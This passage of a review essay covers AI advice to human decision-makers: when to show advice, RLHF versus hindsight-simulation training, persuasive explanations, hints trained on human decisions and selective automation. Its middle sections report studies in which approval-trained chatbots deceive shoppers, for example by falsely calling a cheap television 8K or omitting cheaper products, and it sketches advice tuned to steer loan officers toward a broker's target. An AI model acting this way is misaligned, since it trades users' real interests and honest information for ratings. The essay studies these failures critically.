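The second reason is possible, since less practice could have hidden a real effect, but the tests can't confirm it. The effect in the first test could also have been due to chance, since it appeared in only one of the two groups and was measured on six unaided questions per person. The second test had more people in each group and nine such questions, so it should have been better at detecting a difference of 10 points. Repeating the first test with more people would help show whether its effect was real.

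Even if some kinds of help did teach people more, the learning policy may not have had enough data to find out when to use them. It could learn from only 852 later test answers, while the accuracy policy had 3,408 answers, one for each question with help. Each test answer also reflected everything the person had seen about a concept, along with luck.

The whole second test took a median of about 14 minutes, so "later" meant a few minutes later. The test didn't measure whether people remembered anything the next day.

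#### Learning from explanations that mislead

In the second test, people low in need for cognition who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. This went against the researchers' expectation that people who think harder about advice would both learn more and accept fewer wrong answers.

The first test had shown a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, people answered incorrectly 72% of the time if they saw only an explanation, 63% if they also saw the recommendation and 58% if they had the button. An explanation that praises one exercise may work as a hint, and people who had reached the wrong answer by their own reasoning may have been more convinced by it. They could still learn from the explanation because it was true that running makes Daniel work hard, even though that is no reason to choose it for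 him.

Designers who want to teach people may therefore have to accept more mistakes while they learn. That may be reasonable for a trainee working on practice cases, but much less so for a doctor treating patients. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use such a system should set its goals, not their managers. They also warn that an employer could misuse a stored score of how much a worker likes to think.

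### Deciding whether to show advice at all

Other researchers have focused on the simpler choice of whether to show advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen tested a system that shows advice only where people are likely to need it. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than when they always got advice. They also responded better to the advice they got and kept their advantage where they were stronger than the machine. Buçinca and colleagues report that the experiment achieved complementarity.

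Noti and Chen also found that selective advice helped people learn. This contrasts with the first exercise test, where people low in need for cognition learned least from the policy that withheld help most often. The difference may come from when each system withheld help. Noti and Chen's system withheld advice on cases people could probably handle, which let them practise, and gave it on the others. The accuracy policy withheld help whenever the AI was wrong, whether or not the person knew what to do.

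A system can also learn what to advise and when to advise at the same time. TeamRules, the system in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, gives its advice as short rules about the facts of a case. Its training weights each wrong team decision by the chance that the person would accept advice on that case, so it concentrates on cases where advice could change the decision. Training also adds a penalty whenever the team's decision differs from the one the person would have made alone, because resolving a disagreement takes time and effort. A designer can raise this penalty for people who dislike being contradicted, so that the system contradicts them only when the expected benefit is larger.

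These systems need data collected before they go into use. Modiste, which Bhatt, Chen and colleagues describe in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), instead learns about each new user as she works. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which kind of help works best in which kind of case. One version looks up how well each kind of help worked for her on the most similar earlier cases.

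In experiments with people, Modiste personalised its help within a few rounds. Some people with little skill at the tasks did better with a language model's help on everything, while others needed it only for some tasks. A single policy would have given one group the wrong amount of help.

Modiste's method treats each decision as separate, so it cannot give up some accuracy now for greater skill later. It also cannot learn from a decision until it receives feedback on how good that decision was, which can take years in lending.

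## Language models trained on approval or on outcomes

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, usually without waiting to see how a decision turned out. Ratings are available immediately, but a good rating only shows that someone liked the answer. It doesn't measure predictive accuracy, because people often can't tell whether an answer is true, or decision quality, because people usually rate the answer before they act on it.

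The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

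### How a worse answer can get a better rating

An invented example shows how this can go wrong:

1. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks two shopping chatbots which one to buy.
2. One chatbot falsely lists the cheapest television as 8K. The other correctly recommends a more expensive one.
3. She can't check either answer, so she prefers the one that promises a bargain.
4. Training on her choice makes false good news more likely in future.
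5. She buys the cheap television and discovers that it isn't 8K, but nobody asks her to rate the answer again.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to step 3. The customer rates the answer before she sees its consequences, so her rating depends on what she expects to happen. Because the answer shapes her expectations, a chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

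### Rating advice after the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators rate advice only after learning what it led to. Waiting to see what really happens would be slow and could harm people, so another language model simulates the consequences.

The main test was a shopping task. A customer who needs a particular feature can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot has a table of prices and features that the customer can't see. The customer's real benefit, or utility, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

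The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. In the ordinary version, it picked the shop straight after the conversations, while in the hindsight version, the researchers first told it whether the purchase had the required feature. They used 10,000 of these comparisons to adjust two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tried both the reward-model method described above and direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model.

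As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied but worse off. When Llama-2-7B was trained this way with a reward model, customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their utility averaged −0.71. Training with hindsight instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 and raised average utility to 0.18. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a television for $1,010, although the shop's table didn't specify its resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the right one, which cost $1,438.

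The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person used one of the chatbots to shop for one product, asked about the product's features and price, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
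|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned products) | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings had no significant correlation with how much they benefited, and a company that looked only at first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

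The purchases were imaginary. The experiment also had no group that used an untrained chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from harm done by immediate ratings. A separate test of factual questions gives some indication, with the untrained Llama-3-8B scoring 41%, the version trained on immediate ratings 38% and the hindsight version 52%, although the training had covered only shopping. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) further tested the chatbots trained on immediate ratings and found that the training had made them more indifferent to the truth.

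### Whether simulated consequences can be trusted

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Let U(s) be the customer's utility if the world is in state s, for example if the television really is 8K. Both kinds of rating estimate the average

E[U(s)]

but they draw s from different places. For an immediate rating, s comes from the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can change. For a hindsight rating, it comes from the simulator's predictions, which the chatbot can't change as long as the simulator never receives the conversation. To test this, the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

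But a chatbot can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes even if it has no influence on the simulator's predictions. If a simulator overestimated how satisfied customers would be with extended warranties, the chatbot would learn to recommend them. Such mistakes were unlikely in the shopping task because the outcome depended on whether a table listed a feature. Predicting the results of medical or financial advice is much harder.

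A simulation can also stop too early. Suppose each step after the advice is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and counts 10% less than the step before. The researchers' formula implies that stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two pieces of advice by up to

0.9^(N+1) / 0.1

This is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, where the maximum total gain is 10. Advice with slow effects therefore needs a long simulation, in which errors may build up.

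The success of hindsight training also depends on what the simulation reveals. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, but the hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and left out a suitable one for $770. The customer would see that the $950 dishwasher had the racks and be satisfied, without ever learning about the cheaper one. The researchers also tried a version that revealed everything about the products, which removes the incentive to leave out cheaper options but is less realistic.

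The simulated customers could also have introduced error. In a check with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the language model's preferred shop was always the one most people preferred, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for shopping, where the goal was explicit and the right choice was obvious to anyone who had the facts.

Developers could also collect ratings after people have seen the real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for taking account of how people's judgements change, because a single rating during the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Collecting ratings then would avoid the simulator's errors, but developers would again have to wait for the consequences.

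### Persuasive explanations

Training on approval would be less of a problem if convincing answers also led to better decisions. In an experiment published in May 2026, Marusich and colleagues tested this by varying how persuasive GPT-4o's explanations were. They changed the model's instructions, not its training, so the results show the effect of a persuasive style rather than of approval training.

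Each of the four groups had 80 people. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the other three also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. GPT-4o was right on roughly two-thirds of the cases about students' results and three-quarters of those about income.

More persuasive explanations left people's accuracy about the same, though the researchers had expected people to follow the predictions more often and so decide less accurately. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to discourage some people from following the predictions. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, most clearly when they saw no explanation.

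| What people saw | People who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

Fewer people beat the AI when the explanations were persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person judged only 20 cases, so some would have beaten the AI by luck. The experiment gives no reason to make explanations more persuasive, and only weak evidence that doing so makes decisions worse.

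People can also think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first talked to a language model, some to another person and some to nobody. They rated the language model's advice as better and more convincing than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations on both measures. Average donations were £25.80 after the language model's advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but the differences were not statistically significant. There was no correct amount to give, so the experiment can't measure decision quality.

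### Rewarding a model for the reader's decision

Developers could instead reward a language model when the person reading its answer makes the right decision. Earlier work came close to this. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on both whether their answers were right and whether a simulated listener would accept them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposed training models to write long answers that let readers make calibrated forecasts.

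Few researchers appear to have trained a language model on real people's decisions and then tested it on other people. The best example from 2026 is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, by Shu, Guo and colleagues. Participants read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The language model gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict.

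The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from three leading language models and were right only 51.3% of the time. From these decisions, they trained a human model that predicts q, the chance that a reader with a given post and set of hints will answer correctly. They then had another language model, Qwen 3.6, write eight sets of hints for each new post, and rewarded each set with

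log q

minus small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model. Because of the logarithm, raising q from 20% to 30% earns about three times as much as raising it from 70% to 80%. Training made the hints with above-average rewards more likely.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in three other ways. One version learned from 18,891 human choices between hints, as in RLHF. The researchers rewarded another when its own verdict was right. The third used decisions by a language model simulating a human reader. In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about new posts. The table shows their accuracy, adjusted for differences among people and among posts.

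| Hints people saw | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Trained on the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

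This is strong evidence that the training goal matters. The model trained for its own accuracy was right 85.6% of the time, but its readers were right only 54.7% of the time. People chose hints from the model trained on preferences over untrained hints 62.2% of the time, but that training did little for their decisions. This may be because, when one set of hints for an AI-written post pointed towards an AI author and another towards a human one, people preferred the correct set only 50.8% of the time.

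A language model could imitate shopping decisions, but it was a poor substitute for real readers judging these posts. With the same hints, it judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people, probably because it could already recognise AI writing.

#### What the hints told readers

The successful hints may have worked mostly by revealing the model's verdict. If a post's writer was "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint could point to neatly balanced emotions, which suggests an AI, or to informal emotional language, which suggests a person. On AI-written posts, 81.4% of the hints trained on people's decisions pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40% of every other kind.

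In the original data, people correctly identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards an AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a person. If readers of the new hints had reacted the same way, their accuracy on AI-written posts would have been 0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3%, or about 60%. Their actual accuracy was 60.8%, so the direction of the hints could account for nearly all the result.

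Shu and colleagues left out the verdict so that people would make their own decisions instead of anchoring on the machine's. But if the hints mainly convey a verdict, stating the verdict directly would be clearer and probably more effective. Readers who followed the verdict of the version trained for its own accuracy would have been right about 86% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw a verdict, so it can't show whether hints are better than an ordinary recommendation.

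#### Errors in the human model

The human model overestimated readers' accuracy with the hints it had helped to train, predicting 71.2% when their unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%. It underestimated their accuracy with the hints trained on the language model's own accuracy, predicting 48.4% when people scored 54.7%. Some overestimation is likely whenever training favours the hints that the human model rates most highly, because some of those ratings are too high by mistake. Mind Composed with Machine addressed this by collecting new human decisions after each round of training. Shu and colleagues collected decisions only once, so further rounds of collection and training might improve the hints.

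The groups also didn't all take part at the same time, so differences between visitors to the website could have affected the comparison. But a second task produced a similar gain. People judging whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in Congress were right 61.7% of the time with hints from a model trained on people's decisions, compared with 50.7% without hints. With hints from a model without this training that was shown examples of helpful and misleading hints, they were right 51.2% of the time. The researchers didn't test preference training on this task.

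#### Pointing out what a recommendation missed

In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for finding facts that an existing recommendation missed. For example, one model estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and the language model searches the radiologist's report for facts that would add information to that estimate. A fact earns a reward only if it improves the best decision anyone could make from the available information.

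Suppose the X-ray model gives a group of patients a risk of 40%, and doctors should treat anyone above 50%. Treating nobody is right for 60% of the group. If half the patients have a finding that raises their risk to 65%, and the rest have a risk of 15%, treating only those with the finding is right for 75%, so the finding is worth 15 percentage points. A finding that split the group into risks of 45% and 35% would be worth nothing, because the best decision would still be to treat nobody. The language model also gets no reward for a finding that isn't in the report, which discourages it from inventing facts.

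Guo and colleagues report that the method improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. The reward assumes a decision-maker who uses every fact perfectly, so training needs no data on how people decide. But the method may select facts that a real person would misread or ignore.

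## Automating the cases where the person adds little

In several of the experiments so far, the machine alone was more accurate than the people it advised, even when researchers had designed the advice to suit them. This happened with the loan specialists who saw simplified scores and the online workers who saw facial avatars.

These results suggest an objection to optimising advice, which is that the machine should decide the cases it decides better, and the person should spend her time on the cases where she is better. Researchers call this selective automation. It doesn't require thousands of human responses to train an adviser, and it removes the risk that she will override a correct answer on the automated cases.

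### How often people and AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

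People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. This second comparison varied widely:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
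| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always followed its advice. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

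The meta-analysis supports automating many decision tasks, but it doesn't show that optimising advice fails, because it didn't separate advice trained to improve people's decisions from ordinary predictions. It also measured average performance, which can hide rare but very harmful errors. The losses may also have been smaller in later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023.

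### Evidence from newer models

The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running meta-analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Stronger models have therefore not removed the problem. The 0.35 gap comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

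Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This fits the case for selective automation, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not have caused the better results.

Medical studies also have mixed results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. But people's judgements can still help when nobody has to decide whether to trust the machine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most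 accurate medical diagnoses*, combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because the two made different errors.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the usual experiments underestimate what people can do with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went. When people got both explanations and this feedback, people working with AI scored on average 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain, and no experiment had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

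The other study, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People scored 55.5% alone, and GPT-4o scored 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Talking to a much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, raised their accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions the models couldn't solve by themselves.

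Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to the older experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people received a recommendation but couldn't discuss it. In those experiments, by contrast, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and models. The strongest model in the conversations was GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether people can still add much to the models of late 2026.

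### Choosing what to automate from one curve

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, gives designers a way to use a single set of human decisions to work out which cases to automate in a particular system, which they can't learn from a meta-analysis. The researchers released an expanded version in August 2026.

Suppose a machine produces a calibrated estimate x of the probability that a statement is true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x will classify the statement correctly. If the machine decides alone, it classifies the statement as true when x is above 50% and as false otherwise, so it is correct with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should automate a case when max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x).

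In an invented example, the machine is 95% sure about 60 statements and 55% sure about another 40.

| Machine's confidence | Statements | Machine alone | Person who sees the prediction, V | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 95% | 90% | Machine |
| 55% | 40 | 55% | 70% | Person |

The machine would be right about 79 times if it decided every case, and the person would be right 82 times. If the machine decides the first group and the person decides the second, together they get 57 + 28 = 85 right.

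The designer doesn't need to know why V is 90% in the first row. The person may trust herself too much or stop paying attention, but V includes the effects of any such habit because it measures how often she is right. Economists call a quantity like this a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything about people's behaviour that the designer needs.

#### Predicting the effect of messages nobody has tested

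Designers can also use V to decide whether to give people an exact number or a vaguer message. Suppose a system says "probably true" for two equally common groups of statements, one with a 60% chance of being true and the other with an 80% chance. A statement with this message then has a 70% chance of being true. The researchers assume that people will do as well with the message as with "70%", so the designer can predict its effect without testing it.

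If V is 66% at x = 60% and 78% at x = 80%, exact numbers give an average accuracy of 72%. A vague message that only conveys the average, x = 70%, is worse than this if V(70%) is 70% and better if V(70%) is 75%. In general, exact numbers are best when the curve bends upwards (is convex), and vaguer messages can help where it bends downwards.

When V is convex, the accuracy of three basic designs is an average over all cases:

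- the person always decides and sees x: E[V(x)]
- the machine always decides: E[max(x, 1 − x)]
- whichever is better decides each case: E[max(V(x), x, 1 − x)]

The method assumes that only the overall probability matters, not how the machine arrived at it. This can fail when people and the machine have the same information. Suppose a person always has exactly the same information as the machine, and the machine's message for a group of statements is "50%". If the information leaves every statement at 50%, she can only guess. If it identifies half of the statements as true and half as false, she gets them all right, even though the message is the same.

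### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on short statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities without internet access, and the researchers then calibrated them. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after every statement.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the machine's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%. When the machine's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by accepting the machine's answer.

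The curve was roughly convex, so the recommended design automated statements with probabilities below 33% or above 69% and gave people the exact probability for the rest. The researchers tested this design and four others in September 2024 on a new group of people, who each judged 40 statements.

| Design | Expected from first stage | Result in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything, without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
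| Person decides everything, with one of three broad probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Person decides everything, with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Machine decides confident cases, person decides the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Machine decides confident cases, person decides the rest with exact predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Selective automation beat both full automation and people who were shown the machine's predictions. But once the machine was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. People then saw only predictions between 33% and 69%, which are little help in judging whether a statement is true. The predictions that would have helped them most were on statements the machine had already decided.

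Selective automation also saved people a lot of time. Counting the automated statements, they averaged about 20 seconds per statement with predictions and 16 without. They averaged about 45 when they decided every statement themselves with exact predictions.

The method's forecasts were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error relevant to the assumption was for people working without predictions, who did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the machine were also easier for people. The method doesn't account for this.

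#### Why people didn't follow confident predictions

The main cause was the overconfidence mentioned earlier. When people were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they were certain it was true, it was false 16% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the machine would raise it by 0.1. People got feedback after every statement and still gave the machine too little weight, which suggests that feedback alone isn't enough, at least over 40 statements.

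The cause may be different for professionals. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described a separate experiment with more than 225 radiologists, whose AI tool was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The tool didn't make them more accurate on average, mainly because they gave it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate their abilities but are more open to advice.

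The fact-checkers also made less effort when the machine was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated 100% than on those it rated 50%. This seems to have done little harm overall. The researchers estimate that people's own information became noticeably less reliable only on statements the machine rated below 25%, where the chance that this information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

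### Whether better help would matter on the remaining cases

The near-zero value applies to one kind of assistance, a probability from an unsure machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried other kinds at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their participants checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models, and an AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence on each. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority answer of several people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

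The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's work on the low-confidence sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdicts helped people when the fact-checker was right but misled them when it was wrong, while search results with selected quotations also helped in the first case and did no harm in the second. With the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, 2 points above selective automation alone.

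That is a larger gain than the 0.2 points in the other fact-checking study, but practice may explain some of it. The 89.3% came from an earlier round, and many of the same people took part in later ones. When both conditions were tested at the same time, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 69.3% without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. Those sentences are 15% of the total, so a 4-point gain on them adds about 0.6 points overall. In the final round, more experienced people working without help raised the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the machine's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

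Both studies support selective automation. They also suggest that, to help people with the remaining cases, designers should show them evidence they can check rather than a low-confidence machine prediction.

### What a better machine changes

Because V describes people, the researchers could reuse the curve to estimate what would happen with a stronger machine. In the August 2026 version, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, and used a sample of 5,000 statements.

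| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides everything, with predictions | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixture | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, letting people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than 3 points. The best mixture would still send about one statement in seven to people, but it would be less than half a point more accurate than full automation.

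No people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol in this exercise, and the estimate of the small remaining gain may be too high. In the original experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably helped them on statements it was unsure about. When a model has already searched the web and is still unsure, people may have much less left to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is also probably higher than the table shows, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

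### Reasons to let people decide anyway

#### Information the machine doesn't have

The reply to the case for automation with the most evidence behind it is that doctors and loan officers often have side information, which the fact-checkers lacked, although they could look things up. In the 2024 meta-analysis, in experiments where people alone outperformed AI alone, people with AI did better than either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores did not improve a judge's decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with either the scores or a language model would have led to more classification errors, though the trial doesn't show that private information was the reason. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of similar tools in criminal justice, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

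In principle, the V(x) method can account for side information. If a designer measures V with people who have that information, those people will be more accurate and the method will send them more cases. But V is an average, so it can hide a few cases in which the person knows something decisive.

In a hypothetical example, the machine is 95% sure of its recommendation on each of 100 loans and is wrong about 5. An officer who reviews them all corrects 3 of the errors because of what she learned in interviews, but she also wrongly overrides 8 good recommendations. She gets 90 right and the machine alone gets 95, so the method automates all 100 loans and loses her 3 corrections. If she could intervene only when an interview had revealed something new, and did so correctly, 98 decisions would be right. Neither fact-checking experiment tested a rule like this.

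#### Someone has to be responsible

When the machine decides alone, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), an intensive-care doctor considers an AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The doctor would "still always look" because their licence would be at stake. If every doctor did the same, automation would save no time.

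The argument that a person must decide so that someone is responsible rests mostly on law and ethics. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. Experiments can measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a human decision, but they can't determine who should be responsible. In the fact-checking experiment, people with exact predictions were 2.6 points less accurate than the best form of selective automation. But they were about 3.5 points more accurate than people without predictions, so good advice matters much more when automation isn't allowed. A person can also be responsible without deciding every case. If the law permits it, a hospital could make a named doctor responsible for choosing which cases to automate and for checking samples of the results.

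#### Training the machine on what people don't know

Moehring told Krass that developers could train AI to focus on information people aren't already using, to make the best tool for people rather than the most accurate one. The idea comes from a problem in the radiology experiment, where the radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays but the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own. They counted the shared information twice, and became less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

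The experiment supports the diagnosis but didn't test the remedy. The best evidence for the remedy is the 2024 picture-labelling experiment, in which people became more accurate with a classifier trained to focus on pictures they found difficult. However, that experiment didn't compare this approach with selective automation.

Giving people advice based on different information may not be enough, either. In the fact-checking experiment, the machine's assessments were only weakly correlated with those of unaided people, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Showing people its predictions on the cases left to them still added almost nothing, because those predictions were not very informative. Moehring's proposal would have to produce a machine whose predictions are informative on the cases where people struggle.

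## How much control, understanding and skill the person keeps

A person has no say in cases that a machine decides alone. It is harder to tell how much agency she keeps when she makes every decision herself but uses advice that designers have trained on people's reactions.

Hilgard and colleagues are hopeful because, in their view, a prediction prescribes an action, while a picture or summary only reframes the case and leaves the judging to the person. They cite social science research showing that how a problem is presented affects how well people decide. Every display presents a case in some way, so choosing one that people read well seems no more sinister than choosing a clear diagram for a textbook.

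The training method keeps whatever moves people's decisions towards the target, which raises the worry that it will reward tricks as much as clear diagrams. A scatter plot drawn from the right angle helps a person see a shape that is really in the data, while a picture of a face that makes her uneasy about a loan may lead her to refuse it without knowing why. Both displays get the same score if both decisions are right.

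### Any target can replace the true outcome

Mind Composed with Machine uses its human model ĥ to find advice γ(x) that brings people's decisions as close as possible to the true outcomes. But the method would work just as well if some other target tᵢ took the place of the true outcome in each case i. The training loss would then be

Σ ℓ(tᵢ, ĥ(γ(xᵢ)))

A broker who earns a fee on every loan could set the target to "approve" for all applicants. Training would favor faces, scores or explanations that lead loan officers to approve, and most of the improvement on that target would come from applicants they would otherwise refuse. An inspector who saw only the software and the human model could not tell this system from an honest one. She would have to check the targets or compare the officers' decisions with how the loans turned out.

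Li and Yin's rewritten explanations have succeeded in making people more accurate in some tests and less fair in others. Advice can serve a bad target even when it is strictly true. Suppose the broker tells officers only whether an applicant's score is above 30%, and correctly reports "above 30%" for an applicant with a 35% chance of repaying. The officer's own estimate is 45%. If she gives her estimate 70% of the weight and takes the message to mean 65%, the middle of the range, her combined estimate is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 65 = 51%, and she approves the loan. With the exact score, it would have been 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 35 = 42%, and she would rightly have refused.

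Using true outcomes doesn't make the objective neutral, either. In the loan experiment, the loss function weighted refusing a good loan and approving a bad one equally. A lender and an applicant might disagree with that weighting and with each other, and the officer who uses the advice doesn't choose the weights.

### Experiments that steered people's choices

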